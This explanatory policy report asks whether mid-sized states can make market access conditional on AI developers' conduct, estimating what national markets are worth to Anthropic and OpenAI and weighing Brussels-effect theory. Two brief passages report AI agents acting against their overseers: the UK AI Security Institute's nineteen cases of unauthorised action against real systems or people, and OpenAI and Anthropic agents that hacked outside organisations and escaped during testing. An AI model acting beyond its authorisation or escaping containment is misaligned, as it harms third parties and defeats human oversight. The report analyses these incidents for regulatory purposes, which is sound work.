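# Can mid-sized states make access to their markets depend on how AI companies behave?

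## What it means to make market access conditional

A market-access condition is a legal requirement that a company must meet to offer a service in a country or to keep earning money there. Governments routinely impose such conditions on foreign companies. A carmaker must meet Japanese safety standards to sell in Japan, and a bank that wants British depositors must answer to British supervisors. It is much less clear whether a government with no frontier AI developer at home can make such conditions work on foreign ones. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

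Most governments rely on foreign companies for frontier AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, uses a sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them, American organisations 68 and all others 17. The United States and China also control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and almost every other state reaches the technology through foreign companies' cloud services and programming interfaces.

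### States without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate at the point where a company trains a model, but has some leverage over how companies deploy models through its market, regional influence or rule-making. This differs from the older, disputed use of "middle power" in international relations, which is usually based on military strength, wealth and diplomatic habits. The paper takes its threshold from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both below that threshold as of July 2026.

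Training matters because a model acquires its capabilities there, and every product built on the model inherits them. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children, an example from Schwab and colleagues, depends on its training data and safety tuning, but someone can generate the images wherever the model is on sale. A government that hosts the developer can in principle inspect or halt the training. Other governments cannot, and deal only with the finished product. Schwab and colleagues describe them as governing models built by companies they "cannot license or tax". This is slightly overstated, since Britain introduced a tax on the local revenue of large online companies in 2020, and any state can require a licence to sell something.

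The main cases are the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. All five have rich consumers, capable regulators and close security ties with the United States. They have also already made demands of large American technology companies, over news, encryption, app stores or harmful content, so there is a record to learn from. None of them hosts a frontier AI developer. Neither does the European Union, but it serves better as a comparison because it is a single market of about 450 million people. South Korea is perhaps the closest of the five to having a frontier developer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the South Korean science ministry's count of eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese, and judges that the Korean models do not match the best.

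There are few examples of conditional market access for AI itself. Schwab and colleagues found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have no binding rule in force on general-purpose AI, and that none outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

### What a government can withhold

The bluntest option is to withhold permission to operate. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers companies abroad if they serve British users, and it allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of global turnover, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains. If a company keeps breaking its duties, the regulator Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures". These can require internet providers to block the site in the UK, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running summary of the Act's enforcement.

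A government can also leave the service running but cut off its revenue. Computer Weekly notes that Ofcom has the power to make payment providers or advertisers stop working with a platform. That would hurt a developer that relies on subscriptions more than one that offers a free chatbot to gain users.

Public contracts are a gentler and often easier instrument, because a state can set terms for its own purchases without passing a law. In 2026, Japan published a guideline on buying generative AI. The guideline is not legally enforceable, but its provisions are worded as requirements, and a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". States can use such conditions to ask suppliers for evidence about their systems or to favour domestic suppliers. Anton Leicht, one of the most persistent critics of middle-power regulation, contends in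 *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that large parts of Europe and East Asia already favour domestic suppliers in this way. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument that does so, perhaps because their study covers rules about risk and leaves out industrial policy. Procurement conditions protect the public only where the state is the customer.

Finally, a state can stop one company from buying another. Chatham House recommends that middle powers set up investment reviews with the authority to block acquisitions of strategically important AI capabilities. It cites as a warning DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million. At the time, people saw the sale as a vote of confidence in British AI, but Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss. Blocking acquisitions is a strong power, but it applies only when a developer wants to buy something,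 so a state can't use it to influence what a company does with a model it trained itself in California.

### How companies answer

A company that faces a condition has roughly eight answers open to it.

- It can comply everywhere. After the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, many firms rebuilt their data systems to the European standard and then had no commercial reason to keep a weaker version for other countries, a pattern known as the Brussels effect.
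- It can comply locally. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to set up direct points of contact for the Canadian police.
- It can comply in form only. When South Korea obliged Apple and Google to admit rival payment systems to their app stores, both did so and charged developers who used them a commission nearly as high as before.
- It can withhold a product. Meta launched its social network Threads in about a hundred countries in July 2023 and kept it out of the EU until December.
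- It can withdraw in part, as Meta did in Canada in 2023 when it removed news from Facebook and Instagram rather than pay publishers.
- It can withdraw fully. Ofcom fined First Time Videos, a pornography company, £80,000 for failing to check users' ages effectively. The company paid and then blocked British users, Reed Smith reports.
- It can sue. The message boards 4chan and Kiwi Farms took Ofcom to a federal court in Washington in 2025.
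- It can ask its home government for help. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would work with President Trump to push back against governments that go after American companies.

Companies combine these. A developer might comply in one respect, sue over another and lobby Washington throughout.

### Threats and acts

A government that makes market access conditional usually wants a company to change its behavior and would rather not withhold access. The threat is meant to bring about that change, so if the government ends up blocking the service, the demand has failed. Carrying out a threat matters largely because companies will then believe the next one.

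Canada offers an example. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about the killer's disturbing conversations with ChatGPT since the previous June and had not told the police. Canadian ministers summoned the company and threatened to change the law quickly if it did not improve its procedures, according to the Canadian outlet The Logic. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy sent the AI minister, Evan Solomon, a letter promising to set up police contacts, get better at spotting banned users who open new accounts, and work with the Canadian government on the criteria for referring users to the police (O'Leary 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also met Solomon and agreed to stronger safeguards (Global News, *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards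 following B.C. mass shooting*).

So a threat got results without any new law, though it is hard to tell how much. The most significant change in O'Leary's letter is that OpenAI no longer needs a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before it calls the police, but the company had made that change months earlier. The ministers' clear gain was the contact point they had asked for, which required little of OpenAI. The episode therefore doesn't show how the company would have responded to a more burdensome demand.

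A threat is credible if the other side believes that whoever makes it would rather carry it out than back down. For a government, that depends on whether it already has the legal power to block a service, whether the block would keep people from using it, and whether voters would put up with losing it. The Canadian ministers would still have had to write their law and get it through Parliament.

A company deciding whether to accept a condition has to weigh both its cost and the precedent it sets. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year in profit from a country (the figures are invented) and a new condition would cost $20 million a year to meet. The developer should stay, and the government can reasonably doubt any threat to leave. But if the developer expects five other countries to copy the condition at the same cost, complying would cost $120 million a year, and leaving would be cheaper,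 provided that it deterred the others. A company may therefore abandon a profitable market over a demand that looks small. A government can make a threat to leave less credible by convincing the company that other countries will impose the rule whether or not it leaves.

The company's home government can make threats too. In the United States, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government investigate foreign practices and respond with tariffs or other measures. Such an investigation typically ends within twelve months, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*. Because a trading partner can see the legal power and the timetable in advance, the threat is much more believable than a minister's warning.

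### Two opening positions

One view is that a large market gives whoever governs it regulatory power. The evidence is mostly European. Even Brookings, which thinks Europe has relied too much on regulation and built too little, concedes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that cite the EU's AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. This suggests that companies outside the EU are paying attention to the Act, but not necessarily that they have changed their products to comply with it. Forethought, a research group, urges middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American firms, because a bigger market brings AI companies more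 buyers and higher prices. Several mid-sized markets could also act together. Schwab and colleagues suggest that if a number of sizeable economies required the same things of AI systems, this would shape developers' incentives wherever they are based.

The opposing view is that these markets are too small and too dependent to impose such conditions. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* identifies scale as the constraint that Britain and Canada share. Leicht makes the fullest version of the argument in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He grants that a condition on market entry does not legally regulate how a company develops its models. But he argues that if the market is vital and the company cannot sensibly build a separate model for it, the condition still changes development, and the American government will treat it as a rule that does so. Any developer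 that finds a rule too burdensome can enlist Washington against it. Leicht also thinks the method becomes less effective over time. It worked for the GDPR because mid-level officials could settle the details before heads of government took much interest, but AI rules now attract too much attention to be settled that way.

Dependence on foreign AI weakens a state's threat to shut out a developer, because the state would lose access to the developer's products, and somebody else may cut off the supply first. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a world in which access to frontier AI depends on the US government's permission. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models before relenting. The paper advises middle powers to seek leverage by supplying things the AI industry cannot easily buy elsewhere.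 Canada seems to have drawn a similar lesson. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* reports that the country has given up comprehensive AI legislation in favour of domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues.

The sceptics are right that Europe's experience does not transfer automatically to a country with a fraction of its population. But Leicht is arguing against attempts to steer the development of frontier models from abroad, which is about the most ambitious aim a condition could have. His objection hardly applies to a requirement to provide a police contact point. In an earlier essay he accepted that a big enough consumer market can give AI companies a reason to stay, but warned that regulatory costs might make a less profitable country not worth serving. Much therefore depends on the size of the market and the cost of complying, which both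 vary from case to case.

### The decisions in order

A government that wants to make market access conditional must first estimate what its market is worth to a developer, because that limits what it can demand. It must then choose whether to require a change to the model, a change to the product sold locally, or only paperwork. It has to write the requirement so that it binds a provider with no local office, and work out how to enforce an order against a company whose staff and servers are abroad. It should also consider whether its existing competition law could achieve the same result.

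The company then responds, and the government needs to decide beforehand what it will do if the company removes the regulated feature, suspends or withholds an AI service, resists because the demand would affect users worldwide, or complies formally but changes very little. If the dispute ends in a ban, the government must estimate how many people will get around it. Ministers must also decide how much public anger they can tolerate when a service disappears, and what they will do if the US government retaliates. They would be wise to settle those last two questions before making any threat.

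## Estimating what a national market is worth to an AI developer

A government that threatens to shut out an AI developer needs some idea of what the developer would lose. The best figures come from Anthropic, which applied in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq and had to publish its accounts. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $17 billion. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the company's run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, as about $81 billion at the end of October.

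OpenAI and Google are harder to value. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion. Google builds its Gemini models into its search engine, office software and phones, so much of what Gemini earns is probably counted as sales of older products.

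### Revenue by country

Figures by country are even scarcer. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's IPO filing. That figure combines Britain, Germany, India and every other foreign market, and it comes from a year when the company earned a fraction of what it earns now. A government that wants a better figure could require developers to report their local sales, which would cost the developers very little.

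In the meantime, economic output allows a rough estimate. Britain and Japan each produce about 6 per cent of the world's output outside the United States and China (Anthropic does not sell in China), and Canada, South Korea and Australia about 3 per cent each. If Anthropic's foreign sales follow output, Britain and Japan each supply about 2 per cent of its revenue, the other three about 1 per cent each, and all five together about 7 per cent. The true shares could be considerably higher, because rich countries with a lot of office work probably buy more AI than their output suggests. But the five are unlikely to supply as much as 15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, because that would be nearly half of its foreign sales, and the EU's economy is about 50 per cent larger than theirs combined.

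Ministers are more likely to hear about user numbers, which are a poor guide to revenue. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4 per cent of American internet users will use Anthropic's Claude in 2026, against 36.6 per cent for ChatGPT and 27.4 per cent for Gemini. Anthropic earns a lot despite its small share of users because about 80 per cent of its revenue comes from businesses, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, reports that about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 and together supplied 74 per cent of revenue. If these customers are spread in proportion to revenue, a country with a 2 per cent share would have about 240 of them.

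Anthropic's largest customers are each worth more to it than some countries. Sacra reports that the company's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about 5 per cent each on average. On the estimate above, the average customer in this group is worth more than twice as much to Anthropic as Britain is.

So the harm a government can do to Anthropic depends on whether its rules cover a few hundred firms. Blocking Claude's website would leave most of Anthropic's revenue intact, since subscriptions bring in only about a fifth of it. Rules that covered only Anthropic's direct sales would miss those made through partners such as Amazon and Google, which Eastmoney reports were about 47 per cent of the total in 2025.

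OpenAI looks more exposed to a consumer block, because more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week. But many of them pay nothing, and OpenAI has to pay for the computing power they use. It may currently lose money in a country with millions of free users and few subscribers. It has started testing advertisements on its free and cheapest tiers, which would gradually make such countries more valuable.

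### The stay-or-leave test

Besides profit, compliance costs and precedent, a company has to count whatever else a country gives it. It should stay if

P + V > C + E

where P is the yearly profit from the market, V the yearly worth of its other benefits, C the yearly cost of compliance in that country and E the expected yearly cost of other states copying the rule.

P is local revenue minus the costs that the company would save by leaving, mainly the cost of the computing power used to serve local customers. Unlike the profit in a company's accounts, P does not subtract the cost of training models, which stays the same when one country drops out. Futurum puts Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, at roughly 50 per cent in mid-2026. The figure comes from unaudited material for investors, but it is good enough for an estimate.

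V should include only what the company would lose by leaving the market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) counts top AI talent among Britain's strengths, and Google DeepMind has long had a laboratory in London. But Google could stop offering Gemini to British users and keep its British researchers, so their value adds little to V unless the government is willing to make it harder for the laboratory to operate too. Multinational customers probably add more. A bank with offices in New York and London wants one AI system for both, so a developer that leaves Britain may also lose some of the bank's American business.

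E is a sum over the other states. Each state adds what the rule would cost there multiplied by how much the company's compliance raises the chance that the state adopts it, so a state that was going to adopt the rule anyway adds nothing.

Suppose Britain requires safety reports that cost a developer $20 million a year, and that compliance there makes each of ten other countries 30 percentage points more likely to demand the same. Then C is $20 million and E is 10 × 0.3 × $20 million, or $60 million, for a total of $80 million. These costs are invented, but the estimate of Britain's value has some basis. At 2 per cent of $81 billion in revenue and a 50 per cent margin, Britain is worth about $810 million a year to Anthropic, roughly ten times what the rule would cost. If Anthropic threatened to leave over the rule, ministers could reasonably assume it was bluffing.

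The test is about what a sensible company would do on its own. It leaves out American tariffs, which would fall on the country making the demand rather than the developer.

### What one market can buy, and what five can

The threat of losing a small market is not enough to make a developer meet a large demand. For example, a government might want a developer to stop selling its AI everywhere for a month, perhaps to fix a dangerous fault, and threaten to exclude it from the national market for a year if it refuses. If the developer had $50 billion in yearly revenue, a 50 per cent margin and 3 per cent of its sales in that country, exclusion would cost it $750 million in profit. A month without any sales would cost about $2.1 billion, so the developer would accept exclusion. If five such markets acted together, exclusion would cost $3.75 billion, and the developer would do better to stop for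 the month.

The table repeats the calculation using Anthropic's run-rate revenue and adds the 7 per cent share estimated above for the UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia.

| | Share of sales | Yearly profit at $50bn revenue | Yearly profit at $81bn revenue | Days of worldwide sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One market | 3% | $0.75bn | $1.2bn | 11 |
| The five countries, estimated from output | 7% | $1.75bn | $2.8bn | 26 |
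| Five markets of 3% each | 15% | $3.75bn | $6.1bn | 55 |
| Cost of a one-month worldwide halt | – | $2.1bn | $3.4bn | 30 |

The last column is the same for both companies because revenue and margin cancel out. If the margin is similar everywhere, a market with 3 per cent of a developer's sales is worth 3 per cent of a year's worldwide sales, or eleven days' worth, whatever the developer's size. To judge whether a company can afford a demand of this kind, a government therefore needs to know its market's share of the company's sales, but not the company's revenue.

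To outweigh a one-month halt, a group threatening a year's exclusion must account for a twelfth of the developer's sales, or a little over 8 per cent. The estimate from output puts the five countries just short of that share, but it is rough enough that they might reach it. They would easily exceed it if the EU joined them, since by the same method of estimation, the EU alone supplies about 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets, and they are right about demands of this size.

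A longer exclusion also costs the developer more. Losing a single 3 per cent market for about 33 months would cost it as much as a month's halt. But the company would have to believe that the ban would last that long, through at least one election in most of these countries and with the public asking for the service back.

Acting together also gives the developer less reason to resist. If five states adopt the same rule, the developer can write one set of reports for all of them, which lowers its compliance cost per market. It also has less reason to fear setting a precedent, since several of the likely imitators have already acted. But such a group is easy to break up. When the five hold just over the market share they need, the developer only has to win over one of them for losing the other markets to cost less than complying. It will presumably try to do this by offering the most hesitant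 state a data centre.

### Why a delay is cheaper than a halt

A government might ask a developer to hold back a new model for testing. That costs much less than a halt in sales, because the company keeps selling its existing models and loses only the extra sales the new one would have brought. If a new model would raise sales by 10 per cent (again an invented figure), a month's delay costs a tenth of a month's profit, or about $340 million at Anthropic's current rate. Britain's $810 million a year would then exceed the cost of a worldwide delay of just over two months, though it is far less than the cost of a month without sales. Whether a British rule could cause a worldwide delay depends on how it is drafted.

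This leaves out competition. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them as new releases come out. Mowshowitz (2026) links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models compared badly with its rivals' (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A developer that has to wait while others go ahead could lose customers for much longer than the delay itself. If every developer has to wait equally long, customers have no better model to switch to, and most of that extra loss disappears. A state that wants time for testing would therefore meet less resistance if it imposed the same wait on every developer.

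### Growth, losses and scarce computing power

These estimates go out of date quickly. A 2 per cent share of Anthropic's revenue was worth about $92 million in 2025 and $1.6 billion a year at the October 2026 run rate. Ministers who relied on the last full year's accounts would undervalue their market by a factor of more than seventeen.

Growth also raises the cost of exclusion relative to that of a halt, because a halt costs sales now and exclusion costs sales later, when they are larger. If a developer's revenue doubles steadily over the year of exclusion, a 3 per cent market is worth about sixteen days of current worldwide sales rather than eleven. Fast growth elsewhere is a poor reason to leave a small country if the company could have both, but it can make the country look dispensable to the people running the company. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion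 in October, by Sacra's estimate, and at that pace it adds the equivalent of its British business every ten days.

A national market can be worth keeping even for an AI developer that is losing money. OpenAI made an operating loss of almost $21 billion in 2025, but most of its costs would remain if it left a market. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Without a country that accounted for 2 per cent of its sales at a 50 per cent margin, it would have lost about $740 million.

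Scarce computing power is a more serious complication, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. On one view, it makes small markets easy to abandon. A developer with no spare chips can stop serving Australia and sell the same capacity to customers in Texas, and if they pay as much, it loses almost nothing by leaving. Leicht warns of a similar risk in *Import Imperatives*, where he expects that exporters may at times cut supply to middle powers and use the computing power for training runs or domestic customers. Buyers can't protect themselves by stockpiling, as they can with oil.

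Anthropic's third-quarter results lend this some support. The company spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, which turned a second-quarter profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term capacity costs more than capacity under long contracts. Suppose that a dollar of sales normally takes 50 cents' worth of computing power to serve. If the last chips a company rents cost twice the normal price, the last dollar of sales earns it nothing, and it could drop a small market without losing any profit.

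On the opposite view, developers need every customer they can find because they have promised to pay for so much capacity. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments come to $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines seven of its infrastructure contracts, worth $630 billion, and finds that the company cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value. When a developer must pay for a data centre whether or not anyone uses it, serving one more country costs it very little. P then rises from about half of local revenue towards all of it, which for Britain would mean up to $1.6 billion a year instead of $810 million.

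Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different times. A developer that is short of chips this quarter may have too many in three years, and it can't easily return to a country whose firms have moved to a competitor. Scarcity is therefore a fair reason to pause sales in a country but a weak reason to leave it altogether. Anthropic also may never have been short enough of capacity to choose among customers. It cut its prices between the second and third quarters, which it estimates reduced revenue by about $600 million. A company with a long queue of buyers would not usually do that, although Anthropic may have done so partly because its models had become cheaper to run.

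Developers do not need every customer. Anthropic could do without Britain for a long time, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Sacra. Anthropic also estimated that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms supply 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. If it enforced those rules strictly, it would lose about as much revenue as it earns in the five countries together.

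Leicht thinks that an outright cut-off would ruin the exporting companies' business for a long time. That is believable if they cut off all their foreign customers, but much less so for a single country of 27 million people. In a chip shortage, a developer is more likely to give a troublesome market lower usage limits and later access to new models than to leave it. A government would find this harder to respond to than a departure, since the company could always blame the shortage.

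Forethought suggests two ways for a country to increase what a developer would lose by leaving its market. It can use more AI, so that the developer would lose more sales, but the country's own firms and hospitals would then lose more too. Or it can build secure data centres with developers in return for guaranteed access. When computing power is scarce, the second option is better, because a developer that left would lose computing power as well as customers, provided that the government could stop it from using the data centres to serve other customers.

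## Choosing what to demand: changes to the model, the product or the paperwork

A government can demand changes to the trained model, to the product sold in the country, or only to the documents that the company hands over. The choice determines how much the demand costs and whether the company can comply in one country without changing what it does elsewhere.

### Where a demand applies

Demands on the model include testing it for dangerous capabilities before release, removing hazardous material from its training data and protecting it against theft. These measures benefit everyone the model could harm, most of whom live in other countries. If an Australian rule led a developer to train its model without instructions for making pathogens, Australians would get a tiny share of the added safety, but their government alone would face the dispute with the developer. Meeting such demands can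 also be very expensive for the developer, which may have to repeat part of the training or delay a release worldwide. The demands are hard to confine to one country, since customers everywhere normally use the same model.

Age checks, output filters and labels change only the product. They mainly protect local users. The company has to do some engineering work and loses a few impatient customers, but it can usually switch them on for one country, because it knows roughly where its users are. The EU's labelling rules, which took effect in August 2026, are an example. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI, and AI-made content must carry a machine-readable mark (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

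Risk reports and incident notices are the easiest demands to meet. They help the regulator directly but help the public only if the regulator acts on them or publishes them. Publication also lets people anywhere in the world read a report that the company could otherwise have sent to only one government.

Some demands specify a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply by filtering what European users receive. If people can download the model, they can delete the filter, so the company would probably have to change the model itself. A government that wants the model changed everywhere has to require that explicitly, because a company will normally choose the cheapest fix.

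### Bradford's conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect". *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* sets out the five conditions in her theory. The regulated market must be large, and its regulators must be able to design and enforce the rules. The rules must be strict enough that a company that meets them will probably satisfy other countries too. Demand for the product must hold up under regulation. Finally, the product must be non-divisible, meaning that it makes no sense for the company to make separate versions for different markets.

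Siegmann and Anderljung published the first full-length application of the theory to AI, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), three months before the release of ChatGPT. They looked closely at the cost of separate versions. If a rule requires a change early in development, the company has to split its product at that point and maintain two sets of technology in parallel, which they call "early forking". A label added at the end needs no such split, but they saw a modest chance that companies would keep the labels in other countries anyway, because removing them could look dishonest.

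Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's rules to change products worldwide in some fields, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. They guessed that general-purpose models might be affected, although the draft law did not then classify them as high-risk. Their most confident predictions remain untested because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Their forecast that other countries would copy the law looks too optimistic so far. Apart from Peru, CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and Canada has since given up on comprehensive AI legislation. Schwab and colleagues also list drafts in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, none of which has been enacted.

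For a mid-sized state, market size and divisibility are the hardest conditions to meet. Suppose a rule requires a change to the model, and that making the change for every customer would cost the developer a share g of its worldwide yearly profit, Π. The developer could instead build a separate version for the country at a yearly cost D, or leave and lose the country's share s of its profit. Ignoring precedent and the other benefits of staying, it will change the model everywhere only if

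gΠ < D and gΠ < sΠ

The second condition simplifies to g < s. Britain supplies about 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue on the estimate used earlier, so the company would rather leave Britain than accept a worldwide change that drove away more than 2 per cent of its customers. For the EU, which supplies about 10 per cent of revenue, the limit is 10 per cent. But the first condition may well be stricter. Anthropic's worldwide profit, before the cost of training, is about $40 billion a year at its October 2026 run rate. If a separate British version cost $100 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would build it rather than accept a worldwide change that cut its profit by more than 0.25 per cent.

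A British rule that makes the model noticeably worse will not set a world standard. People often worry that strict rules would drive companies out instead, but with $810 million a year at stake in Britain, a developer would rather build a British version or launch there later than leave.

The other three conditions are less discouraging. Some mid-sized states have more regulatory capacity than their size suggests. Across ten test runs, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. These states still lack the power to act on such findings. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's can impose consequences.

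A rule weaker than the EU's adds little, because companies that sell in Europe already meet a tougher one. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, while South Korea's threshold is ten times higher. To change a model worldwide, a mid-sized state would have to go beyond the EU, but that raises the cost of complying and makes the company more likely to build a local version.

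Demand for frontier models would probably survive modest regulation of all developers, since few companies make these models and many businesses now depend on them. Large firms might still be able to avoid a national rule by buying access through an office abroad.

### Is AI compliance divisible?

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, doubts that the EU's AI rules will spread as the GDPR did. As Schwab and colleagues describe his argument, AI compliance can be split by market in a way that data protection compliance could not. A developer can sell the same trained model everywhere, give its European customers a full set of risk assessments and disclosures, and give everyone else the minimum. Producing two levels of paperwork is cheap because the expensive part, building the model, is already done.

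M. V. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in 2025, takes the opposite view of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, she argues that the code's safety measures act on the model throughout and that a separate model for each market would cost too much, so the code becomes the worldwide baseline for every company that signs it.

They disagree less than they seem to, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. He accepts that safety measures may eventually require changes to the model itself, and that the EU could then influence practice elsewhere if it specifies its requirements early enough.

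Whether a company can limit a change to one market depends on the measure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples from the code. Filtering the training data affects every copy of the model. Protection against theft can't be confined to Europe either, because a thief who steals the model in California can use it anywhere. But the code also lists staged access, which means releasing a model to a few users before the rest, and a company can easily do that country by country. Safety tuning, the later training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, falls in between. A developer could tune one model in two ways for far less than the cost of training two, but would have to test and maintain both versions. Iradukunda is therefore right about much of the code, but "throughout" is an overstatement.

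Testing also has an effect that is hard to confine to one market. If a company learns from a European evaluation that its model can help someone build a weapon, it also knows this when it sells the model in Brazil. It may still sell the model there, but it could no longer plead ignorance in court.

Paperwork requirements can also spread from one country to others, if one set of documents is cheaper to produce than several. *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (Christoph 2026) proposes that every report to the EU include a standard summary of which version the company tested, how much access the testers had, what methods they used and which hazards they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then read the summary and decide whether the evaluation met its own standard, without paying for another one. If the EU accepts reports in any form, each country will design its own template and a company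 could end up preparing five packages. A mid-sized state can require a copy of what the company already sends to Brussels, so it matters less that companies can prepare different paperwork for each market.

### The EU code and who follows it

The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to assess the risks of each model and report the results to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators and publish summaries of their reports, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

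The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that Google agreed to sign while warning that the code could slow AI in Europe, and that Meta's Joel Kaplan complained of over-reach. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act and show its compliance some other way.

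The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $140 million, while exclusion from the EU would cost the company around $4 billion a year in profit at its current rate of sales. The power to restrict sales is therefore far stronger than the power to fine. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

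The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked into outside organisations during the summer. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient. Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings may open in December or be delayed until January.

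The case has two weaknesses. The EU's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The agents also escaped while the companies were testing them, and lawyers say the Act doesn't cover these incidents because it exempts research. Any state that regulates only models already on sale will have the same problem. A state could instead refuse to admit a model whose developer had not contained it properly during testing, much as drug regulators can reject a medicine whose trials broke the rules.

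### Borrowing rules that already exist

A mid-sized state can avoid most of these problems by requiring what companies already do for the EU or California. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents. A company that already does this can do the same for Canada at little extra cost, and has little reason to fear setting a precedent. It would also struggle to persuade anyone that Canada's requirements make the market unprofitable.

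A state that copies EU or Californian paperwork requirements into its own law can enforce them itself. Otherwise, a Canadian minister has no right to see a report that a developer files with Californian officials, and an Australian regulator can't enforce a promise made to the EU. Under a domestic law, the regulator can demand the document and penalise a false one, and it would keep these powers if the EU or California weakened its rules.

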